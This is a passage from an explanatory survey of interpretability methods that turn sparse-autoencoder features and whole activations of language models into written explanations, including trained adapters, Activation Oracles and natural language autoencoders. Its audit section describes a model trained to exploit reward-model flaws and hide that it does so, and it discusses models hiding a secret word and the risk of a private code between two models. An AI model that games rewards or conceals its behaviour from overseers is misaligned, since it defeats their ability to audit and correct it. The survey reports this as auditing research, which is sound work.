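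Steering's explanations of these features had a high IoU with the active patches, which is separate evidence that steering was often right about them. Because the researchers chose the 300 features for their large IoU gaps, the sample can't show how common the bias is in the whole dictionary, but it does show that the bias exists and affects more than a few isolated cases.

For Gemma 3 with heatmaps, the paper reports 125 of 300 features as 47.7 per cent, but 125 of 300 is 41.7 per cent. If the percentage is correct, the count should be 143.

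Either way, the hybrid keeps most of the mistakes when the explainer sees heatmaps. In Gemma 3 it makes 116, which is 93 per cent of 125 or 81 per cent of 143, and in InternVL3 it keeps 94 per cent. An inserted direction seems to have little influence when the explainer also sees five whole photographs of birds. Masks without steering are associated with over 80 per cent fewer of these errors for top images, although the 300 selected features may differ between rows.

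The heatmap results also help explain why the scores disagree. If a feature responds to branches and its explanation mentions a bird on a branch, the generated pictures will contain branches and activate the feature, so AUROC can be high. IoU is lower because the segmentation model marks the bird as well. This would account for heatmaps improving AUROC but lowering IoU, and it means a high AUROC doesn't rule out contextual bias.

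Masks can also mislead because attention moves information between patches, so the patches where a feature is active are not always the ones that activate it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point this out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trace a feature's activation back to the patches that cause it, and check the result by inserting those patches into images. One "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose together, not merely an open mouth. If its activity were concentrated on the mouth, a mask would hide the eyes and nose, and the explainer would probably write "open mouth". That explanation could still get a high IoU, because the score treats the active patches as the correct answer.

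## Training a model or an adapter to describe feature vectors

Without training, self-explanation requires a suitable insertion strength for each feature, and the model tends to answer with a dictionary definition even when the feature has no meaning to define. Training can help with both problems because external methods have already labelled millions of features. Researchers can insert a feature's vector, compare the model's answer with the existing label, and adjust the model or an adapter until the answers improve.

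Three designs differ in what they adjust. Pepper and colleagues train a small map in front of a frozen model. Meng and colleagues train the later layers of the model itself. *SAEExplainer* adds a second stage of training, in which the feature's own activations decide which of two explanations is better. (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also fine-tunes on feature labels, mainly to test whether a model explains itself better than other models can.)

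### A frozen model and a trained map

Pepper and colleagues ask the model for the meaning of a placeholder word, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, and replace the placeholder's embedding with

f(h) = αh + b

Here h is the feature's decoder direction rescaled to length 1, α is a learned number, and b is a learned vector. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so α and b together contain 4,097 trained numbers.

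Each training example pairs a vector h with a label y made up of T tokens. The loss measures how improbable the model finds the label after reading the question:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | question containing f(h), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training changes α and b to reduce this loss. The error signal passes back through the model's layers, but their weights stay fixed.

The vectors come from three sources. Two provide SAE features for Llama-3.1-8B with machine-written labels: the public Llama Scope collection and an SAE from the company Goodfire with 45,418 labelled features. The third is the set of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topic vectors, each with about 17 descriptions written by Claude.

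Because α and b are the same for every feature, the adapter can't store the label of any particular one. For two features,

f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

so any difference between their explanations has to come from the two directions and how the frozen model processes them.

### What the bias vector learns

The table gives the loss on Llama Scope features that the adapters were not trained on. U and V are narrow matrices, so the extra term UVᵀh depends on only 64 directions in the input, while W is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

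| Inserted vector | Trained numbers | Loss on unseen features |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 4.834 |
| αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.646 |
| Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

At a loss of 4.834, the model gives the tokens of the correct label a geometric mean probability of about 0.8 per cent. This rises to about 17 per cent at a loss of 1.787 and about 20 per cent at 1.619. The best adapter lowers the loss by 3.215, and adding b to αh accounts for 2.756 of that, or roughly 85 per cent.

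That figure is a share of the reduction in loss, not of the improvement in explanations. The vector b is the same for every feature, so it can't carry information about any one of them. Pepper and colleagues looked at what it does carry by inserting a zero vector, which leaves only b. Each adapter then produced a typical label from its training set. The one trained on Llama Scope produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", the one trained on Goodfire's labels described the assistant providing a list of options, and the one trained on Wikipedia described the composer of *Eugene Onegin*.

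They also trained an adapter on Goodfire labels converted to capital letters. With the feature's vector scaled down to a strength of 0.5, so that b dominated, every explanation came out in capitals, but only 13 per cent of the texts written from the explanations activated the feature. This hit rate peaked at 43 per cent at a strength of 2.1, where four fifths of the explanations were still in capitals. At 5.5 it fell to 25 per cent, and hardly any explanations were in capitals. So b mostly supplies the form of an answer and the feature's direction supplies the content, and explanations get worse when either one dominates.

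Much of the 85 per cent probably comes from teaching the model to write something that looks like a feature label. This is useful, since an untrained model starts writing a dictionary definition whether or not one makes sense. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Adding UVᵀh reduced the loss on Llama Scope, but among adapters trained on Goodfire's labels, it lowered the hit rate on unseen Goodfire features from 59.2 to 55.2 per cent.

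### Why larger adapters overfit

The full matrix W can treat every direction differently, so it can memorise the training features. On Llama Scope, its loss was 0.64 on those features but 1.743 on unseen ones. Pepper and colleagues compare the result to a lookup table. Stopping early doesn't fix this, because the adapter with UVᵀh was already doing better after one pass through the data.

On Wikipedia topics, however, the full matrix worked best. The number of labels doesn't seem to be the cause, although each topic has about 17 descriptions and each SAE feature has only one label. When Pepper and colleagues trained on Wikipedia with one label per topic, the loss on unseen topics kept falling. When they trained on SAE features with six labels each, the loss on unseen features began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass through the data.

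The geometry of the vectors is a more plausible explanation. About 200 dimensions contain over 90 per cent of the variation among the topic vectors, whereas SAE features spread across nearly all 4,096. If the inputs vary in only 200 dimensions, only about 0.8 million (200 × 4,096) of the 16.8 million numbers in W make much difference, so W is effectively a much smaller adapter on this data.

A map that suits one kind of vector can also worsen explanations of another. All the adapters in the next table explain vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give hit rates from generation scoring, and the third shows how often the correct Wikipedia topic was the closest match to the explanation.

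| Adapter and training data | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| αh + b, Llama Scope | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| αh + b, Goodfire | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| αh + b, Wikipedia | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Wh + b, Wikipedia | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| Untrained | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Existing labels with paraphrases | 41.1% | 56.1% | – |

The full matrix trained on Wikipedia is the best at naming topics, but it does worse than the untrained method on SAE features. The simple adapter trained on the same topics beats the untrained method on both SAEs, although it wasn't trained on any SAE features. A single simple adapter can also work for every layer. Pepper and colleagues trained one on Llama Scope features pooled from all 32 layers, and it did slightly better than 32 separate adapters, although its input didn't identify the layer.

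### Beating the labels it learned from

In Llama-3.3-70B, the simple adapter trained on Goodfire's labels reached a hit rate of 69.7 per cent on unseen features. The existing labels for those features scored 50.0 per cent. Adding five paraphrases raised that to 60.4 per cent, which cut the adapter's lead from about 20 percentage points to about 9.

Scoring the winning labels again in a separate round also mattered. When the test instead reported the scores used to choose the winners, the adapter got 71.4 per cent and the repeated labels got 54.8 per cent. Each set of repeated labels was six identical copies of one label, so its gain of almost five points from choosing the highest score was luck.

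The adapters' lead over the labels depends on the model and the test. In Gemma 2 9B, the simple adapter scored 38.9 per cent and the paraphrased labels 39.1. On detection scoring for Llama Scope, the best adapter matched the existing labels at 0.722, but the adapter with the highest hit rate scored 0.677. Generation scoring favours narrow explanations, so part of the gain in hit rate may come from explanations that are more specific rather than more accurate overall.

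A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose that, for a group of features the model processes similarly, 60 per cent of the labels are right and the rest are wrong in twenty different ways, each making up 2 per cent of the total. A model that learns these proportions gives the right kind of label a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.02. If it always writes the most probable answer, it will be right every time. Pepper and colleagues make the same point with regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the noisy points around it.

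This works only when the mistakes differ from one another. If the explainer described most features in a group too broadly, the broad description would be the most probable answer and the adapter would learn to repeat it. The feature for event listeners shows that the adapter can avoid repeating a vague label, but 50 other features shared that label, so the labelling tended to produce vague ones.

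### Finding the unstated step

SAE features are supposed to represent one thing each, while an ordinary activation may mix several. To see whether the adapters also work on activations, Pepper and colleagues used prompts with an unstated middle step. To complete "The author of *The Republic* was born in the city of", a model presumably has to get from the book to Plato, then from Plato to Athens. Plato, the bridge entity, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

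They sampled 500 such prompts from those that Llama-3.1-8B completed correctly without writing out any reasoning. For each prompt they took activations from 32 layers and 20 token positions and generated ten descriptions of each activation. A bridge entity counted as found if any of these 6,400 descriptions named it. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics found 91.0 per cent of the bridge entities, and the untrained method found 56.4 per cent.

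With 6,400 attempts per prompt, a method can succeed even if it names the entity very rarely. On prompts where both the adapter and the untrained method succeeded, the adapter named the entity in 4.26 per cent of its descriptions (about 270 mentions per prompt) and the untrained method in 0.38 per cent (about 24). This elevenfold difference is more convincing than the headline percentages.

The result depends on the adapter's training data. An adapter trained on SAE labels found only 66.4 per cent of the entities and often described the current token instead. This makes sense, because many SAE features represent particular tokens. The Wikipedia adapter had learned to name people, places and other encyclopaedia subjects, which is close to what the test requires.

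Finding the entity doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. In a web summary of their work, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) examine a prompt about the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. At the end of "Poems", up to nine in ten of the adapter's descriptions at a single layer named Pablo Neruda, before the model had processed the part of the prompt about a country of birth. The activation could already represent Neruda, or it could represent the title, and later layers could supply the author when the model describes the activation. The same doubt applies to Patchscopes when it names a country's capital.

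### Fine-tuning the layers after the injection

In SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues train much more of the model. They insert a feature's decoder direction at the output of one layer and fine-tune the later layers and the output matrix. That layer and everything before it stay frozen, so the space in which the SAE's directions are defined doesn't change.

The prompt tells the model that it will experience an internal intervention and ends with "The target concept is:". At the last four tokens of the formatted prompt, each activation hₛ becomes

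hₛ′ = hₛ + α n̄ v̂

where v̂ is the decoder direction rescaled to length 1 and n̄ is the average length of the four activations before the insertion. If n̄ is 50 and α is 0.2, every feature adds a vector of length 10. This fixes the strength relative to the surrounding activations, so nobody has to search for it separately for each feature. As with the adapter, the loss is the cross-entropy on the tokens of an existing label.

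Results hardly changed for values of α between 0.1 and 1 but collapsed at 0.01. Meng and colleagues trained a separate verbalizer for each value, so the experiment shows that the model can be trained to describe vectors at many strengths. It doesn't show whether a verbalizer trained at one strength would work at another.

Meng and colleagues took their training labels from Neuronpedia but had to discard most of them. In a hand check of 200 features from a Gemma 3 27B SAE, the strongest examples of 155 had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5 per cent of the features had both a clear pattern and a correct label. For both training and testing, they used a judge model to keep only features with consistent examples and specific, well-supported labels.

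The main measure is agreement with the existing label on unseen features. These are the results for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B:

| Training examples | Agreement with existing label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,500 examples, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed to learn the task. But the starting point of 1.6 per cent probably understates what an untrained model can do, because it comes from one attempt with a prompt and strength chosen for the trained version. Kharlapenko and colleagues got agreement on about half of the features in a much smaller model by trying 32 strengths. Their judge and features were also different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

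The judge was lenient and accepted an explanation if one concept included the other or the two were strongly associated, so "food" would agree with "lemons". Agreement was 56.1 per cent on a stricter selection of features and 80.5 per cent on 200 features with low index numbers, which this type of SAE prioritises in training. Agreement was lower in later layers, and with 12,000 examples it fell from 48.1 per cent at layer 16 to 24.5 per cent at layer 53. This may be because fewer layers remained to turn the vector into words, although each layer also has its own SAE with different features.

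### New dictionaries and combined features

Meng and colleagues tested their verbalizer, without further training, on a smaller SAE from the same layer, with about 65,000 features instead of 262,000. Agreement was 64.4 per cent, higher than on the original SAE. The verbalizer clearly learned something about the layer's activations that isn't specific to one SAE, rather than just memorising the features it was trained on. The higher agreement doesn't mean that transfer improves the explanations, because the smaller SAE may have easier features.

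They also inserted two features together, each at half strength:

hₛ′ = hₛ + α n̄ (½v̂₁ + ½v̂₂)

The verbalizer described one feature as "love and enthusiasm" and another as "coffee and its contexts". It described the two combined as "love of coffee". Combining a feature for river names with one for overflowing gave "river overflow". The verbalizer was trained only on single features, so it must have some ability to relate two meanings. These are selected examples, and Meng and colleagues don't report how often combining features works.

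Inserting the reversed direction −v̂ instead of v̂ changed one feature's explanation from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan". It also changed another feature's explanation from "lessons" to "lesson plan", although the two features' directions were almost perpendicular. This consistency suggests that the verbalizer responds to the sign of the vector. But an SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so −v̂ may have no meaning to the model, even though the verbalizer produces a sensible phrase for it.

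Some of the unreversed explanations fix an error typical of the untrained method. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the feature was always most active. For a feature active on words such as "guarana" and "gucci", it wrote "gu- prefix". Kharlapenko and colleagues had great difficulty getting a spelling like "Char" from a model without training. Agreement scores don't reflect these improvements because they are calculated with the existing label as the right answer.

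### Letting the feature choose between explanations

Training a model to copy labels teaches it what explanations look like, whether or not the labels are correct. *SAEExplainer* therefore starts with supervised training on 10,000 to 40,000 Neuronpedia labels, then uses the feature's activations to correct what the model has learned. It inserts the feature's decoder direction at a placeholder after the second layer, scaled to match the length of the activation already there.

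The second stage repeats the following steps for thousands of features:

1. The model writes six different explanations of a feature.
2. A second language model writes four short texts from each explanation.
3. The researchers run the texts through the model under study. Each explanation's score is the feature's highest activation in any of its four texts.
4. The explanation with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the best of those that score at least 15 per cent lower.

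If the six scores are 40, 36, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the model learns to prefer the explanation that scored 40 over the one that scored 33. Comparing two high-scoring explanations teaches it a finer distinction than comparing 40 with 0 would. The researchers drop features if no explanation reaches a minimum activation or if the six scores hardly differ.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). If y⁺ is the preferred explanation and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

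−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an explanation, π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the loss. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred explanation more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than the copy does. After one round, the improved model writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and the researchers train it again.

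In one example, the model explained a feature as "HTML tags and their attributes" after supervised training, and as the opening tag for a table footnote after the first round of DPO. None of the texts written from either explanation activated the feature strongly. After the second round, the explanation was about superscript tags, and all the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. For one Llama layer, the first round raised generation accuracy by 26 per cent, the score for activating inputs by 20 points and the score for effects on the output by 5 points. The gains from the second round were smaller.

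### Results against Neuronpedia and Activation Oracles

*SAEExplainer* compares its explanations with Neuronpedia's default labels, with better labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for the site, and with those from Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Each cell gives three percentages. The first is the share of texts written from the explanation that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. The second and third are the pass rates on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests. The comparison used 300 unseen features per layer.

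| Model and layer | Activation Oracles | Neuronpedia default | Neuronpedia with Claude | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 20 / 59 / 62 | 21 / 63 / 63 | 40 / 71 / 63 | 46 / 77 / 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27 / 65 / 63 | 28 / 70 / 57 | 49 / 86 / 63 | 55 / 84 / 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 31 / 42 / 71 | 34 / 49 / 69 | 56 / 61 / 72 | 58 / 68 / 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 22 / 51 / 70 | 28 / 56 / 69 | 50 / 75 / 73 | 52 / 78 / 77 |
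| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 30 / 55 / 61 | 38 / 67 / 64 | 44 / 73 / 62 | 54 / 83 / 68 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 10 / 27 / 35 | 16 / 38 / 33 | 19 / 42 / 39 | 27 / 51 / 38 |

The trained model scored much higher than the default labels it was trained on. Claude's labels came much closer to the model's scores, within 3 to 9 points on the first measure. Activation Oracles scored at or below the default labels on most measures, but they were trained to answer many kinds of questions, not specifically to describe SAE features.

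The first measure closely matches the training reward, since both have a language model write texts and then check the activation. The two use different prompts, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The output test is more independent, because training did not reward explanations for describing the feature's effects. On this test, the trained model scored 4 to 9 points higher than Claude's labels in five of the six layers. In the sixth, all the methods were close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

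A small test with people also avoids the overlap. Three annotators read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. On 50 features, they averaged 43.7 correct answers with *SAEExplainer*'s explanations, 40.7 with Claude's labels and 31.0 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. *SAEExplainer*'s lead over the default labels is clear, but 50 features are too few to tell whether its explanations are better than Claude's labels.

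Explanations also became easier to tell apart. The researchers took the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had explanations among the most similar tenth. The share would be 10 per cent if the two kinds of similarity were unrelated. It was 15.9 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7 per cent for Claude's and 3.7 per cent for the trained model's. This improvement addresses the problem McCann described, of many features sharing one label.

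However, the researchers conclude that selecting for maximum activation narrows an explanation's meaning, because raising the number of candidates per feature from two to ten increased generation accuracy but lowered the output score. The score in step 3 makes this narrowing likely, since an explanation can win with only one strongly activating text out of four. If a citrus feature responds most strongly to lemons, "lemons" can score higher than "citrus fruit". For the feature for "Hates" in film titles, the text written from the trained model's explanation packed in three such titles and activated the feature to four times the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence of what triggers the feature, but it doesn't show much about how the feature behaves in ordinary text.

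### What each design takes from external labels

Every SAE label in these training sets came from an explainer that read activating examples. The models therefore learn to describe what activates a feature, although the decoder direction they receive determines what the feature adds to the activations. For example, a label about competition would train the model to omit war from its description of the feature that activates on business competition and promotes words about war.

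The simple adapter is the least able to copy individual mistakes, but its bias vector still learns the labels' style and typical breadth. Pepper and colleagues can avoid feature labels by training on Wikipedia topics, where the prompt determines the right answer. That replaces one bias with another, since an adapter that tends to name composers may name one for a feature about punctuation.

SAEVerbalizer depends more heavily on the external method. Its filter keeps features that an external explainer has already described well, and its main score is higher when its explanations agree with those descriptions. It is unknown how well it explains the large majority of features, which have no clear pattern, but it will produce explanations for them too.

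*SAEExplainer* can move away from its first labels, but only towards explanations it proposes itself. If none of its six candidate explanations activates a feature after the supervised stage, the researchers drop that feature from the second stage, so the worst misunderstandings may get no direct correction. It is also unclear how the method compares with SAEVerbalizer. Meng and colleagues could not test the two side by side because the two methods used different models and the team knew of no public release of the other method's trained explainers.

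Removing written labels from the training doesn't remove the narrowness. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write example texts for a vector v instead of a description. The reward for a text x is

s(v, x) = the highest cos(v, hₜ(x)) over its tokens t

where hₜ(x) is the activation of the unmodified model at token t. For SAE features they use the encoder direction, which is closer to what triggers the feature. At least one of eight texts activated 89 per cent of unseen features. But when another language model wrote descriptions from such texts, a judge using them recognised only 38 per cent of the real passages that activated the feature, against 71 per cent with descriptions based on corpus examples.

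De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours the single best text and gives no credit for variety. Their method also failed on 29 per cent of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1 per cent of features for topics. They suspect that a single direction sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which a feature is active. If so, better labels wouldn't help any of these designs with such features, because the vector they receive lacks that information.

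## Decoding whole activations into text

Trained verbalizers such as SAEVerbalizer receive one feature's direction at a time. Researchers can also train a model to describe a whole activation, the full residual stream vector at a token. This doesn't require an SAE, and the description can draw on the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

A whole activation is harder to describe than a feature. Hundreds of features may be active on one token, so any short description leaves most of them out, and two descriptions with nothing in common can both be right. An activation also comes from one place in one text, so there are no activating examples to compare. It contains information about the preceding text too, so a decoder may do well just by recovering that text, which anyone with the transcript could already read.

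### Questions about activations

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language. Their training data consists of synthetic conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a personality or a rule, such as acting like a pirate. The system prompt determines the right answer to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and a copy of the model learns to answer them when given activations from the conversation.

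Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a model that receives activations together with a written question. The prompt contains one placeholder for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the researchers add each activation vᵢ to the placeholder's own activation hᵢ:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

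The injection strength is relative to the activations already at the placeholders, as in SAEVerbalizer. In a trial that replaced hᵢ at this layer, as in LatentQA, the activations there grew 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt (LatentQA data) | 64,000 | The system prompt |
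| Yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predicting the words just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can provide more training data for it. Adding each kind of data generally helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Training an oracle to read Qwen3-8B takes only about 10 hours on one H100 processor.

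### Recovering what fine-tuning put in

The most informative tests use questions whose answers appear nowhere in the input text. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recorded each model's activations as it responded to a demand for the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

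They also fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, with the attributes shuffled so that they could not be guessed from the person's name. The oracle received the activations from "My name is" followed by a name, and had to identify attributes such as the person's favourite food. On the open models it was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was right 35 per cent of the time.

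The open fine-tuned models could answer more than 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they had learned. But a model may not retrieve someone's favourite food just from reading their name, in which case the activations wouldn't contain it. So the low score doesn't show how much of the information in the activations the oracle missed.

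In a third test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as it could using an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. The oracle had not been trained on difference vectors either.

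A user can't easily tell these successes from guesses, because the oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty. It produces an answer even when the activation contains little relevant information.

### Better questions and fewer inventions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of the guessing on the LatentQA data. Its questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, so training on them can reward vague or invented answers.

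Their replacement uses reasoning that the model under study wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also inserted activations from five neighbouring layers, used the model's own reasoning for the word-prediction task, and doubled the injection strength.

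These changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built, where guessing scores 0. On its own, replacing the LatentQA questions raised the average to 0.310. Doubling the injection strength hardly changed the average but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79 to 85 per cent. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe is probably enough for someone who already knows what to look for.

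Checking whether repeated answers agree can also filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. Keeping a word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but left an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers by checking whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

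1. The researchers run the frozen original on a text and take the activation h at one token, rescaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a placeholder's embedding and writes an explanation z, a few short paragraphs long.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z). It never receives h.
4. The researchers measure the error ‖h − R(z)‖² and use it to train both models.

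Training aims to minimise this error, averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward, so explanations that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

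where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs without any preparation produced garbled explanations even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model would probably be considering at the end of each of a set of text snippets. They train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

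An NLA takes much more compute than an Activation Oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### An audit with a known answer

To test whether the explanations are useful, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The target learned about these flaws from synthetic documents describing a fictional academic paper. It then learned to exploit them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeds if it discovers that the target has learned about the flaws and is exploiting them.

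According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the target's training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the motive behind them, which sometimes appeared explicitly in NLA explanations.

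This is a clear improvement, although the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. Success also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one trained two thirds of the way through didn't. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. That seems reasonable, but it probably favours tools that give their evidence in words. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so it may already have contained information about the fictional paper.

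### False statements

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the text. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are usually related to the passage's subject, and that claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64 per cent of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

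Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes in the explanations. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Despite that difference, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their NLAs and rose in smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. One judge model read only the explanation and tried to choose the text's true continuation from ten options. Another judge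 checked the explanation's claims against the text.

| Model explained | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims the text didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be very informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. Some of those claims could still be true of the activation, because a model may represent something the text doesn't state, but that possibility doesn't justify an invented name or quotation.

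### What reconstruction tests

The reconstruction test needs no human labels and applies to every activation. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it checks whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. For instance, if the verbalizer always wrote "king" for texts about queens, the reconstructor could learn what "king" stood for, and the score wouldn't drop.

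Zhang and Turner trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and a second whose starting descriptions were deliberately false. The normal one reached an FVE of 0.70, and the second reached 0.68 even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

Part of the reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the text's last word correctly. The final paragraph of an NLA explanation usually concerns the last token, and an NLA that started from only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a similar result for Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation reached 0.64. Much of a good score may therefore come from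 information about the last few words, which is of little interest to an auditor.

Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, in which case training does not push the model to remove it.

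Single claims also seem to matter little to the score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's explanations with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on the reconstruction, but it became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

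In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), the reconstructor matched an activation to its own explanation, rather than one from another conversation, in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that could be chance. The test also assumes that the original explanation is true, but some of the claims may have been false before they were altered, in which case the original would not be a better match.

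More worryingly, the two models might develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words in ways a reader wouldn't guess. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on small artificial datasets. Full-sized NLAs have shown little sign of them so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, and Denamganaï got a similar result with rewriting.

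### Changing the reward

The reconstruction error can also overlook true information. For vectors of length 1, ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, the best possible reconstruction u points along μ and has an expected error of

2 − 2‖μ‖

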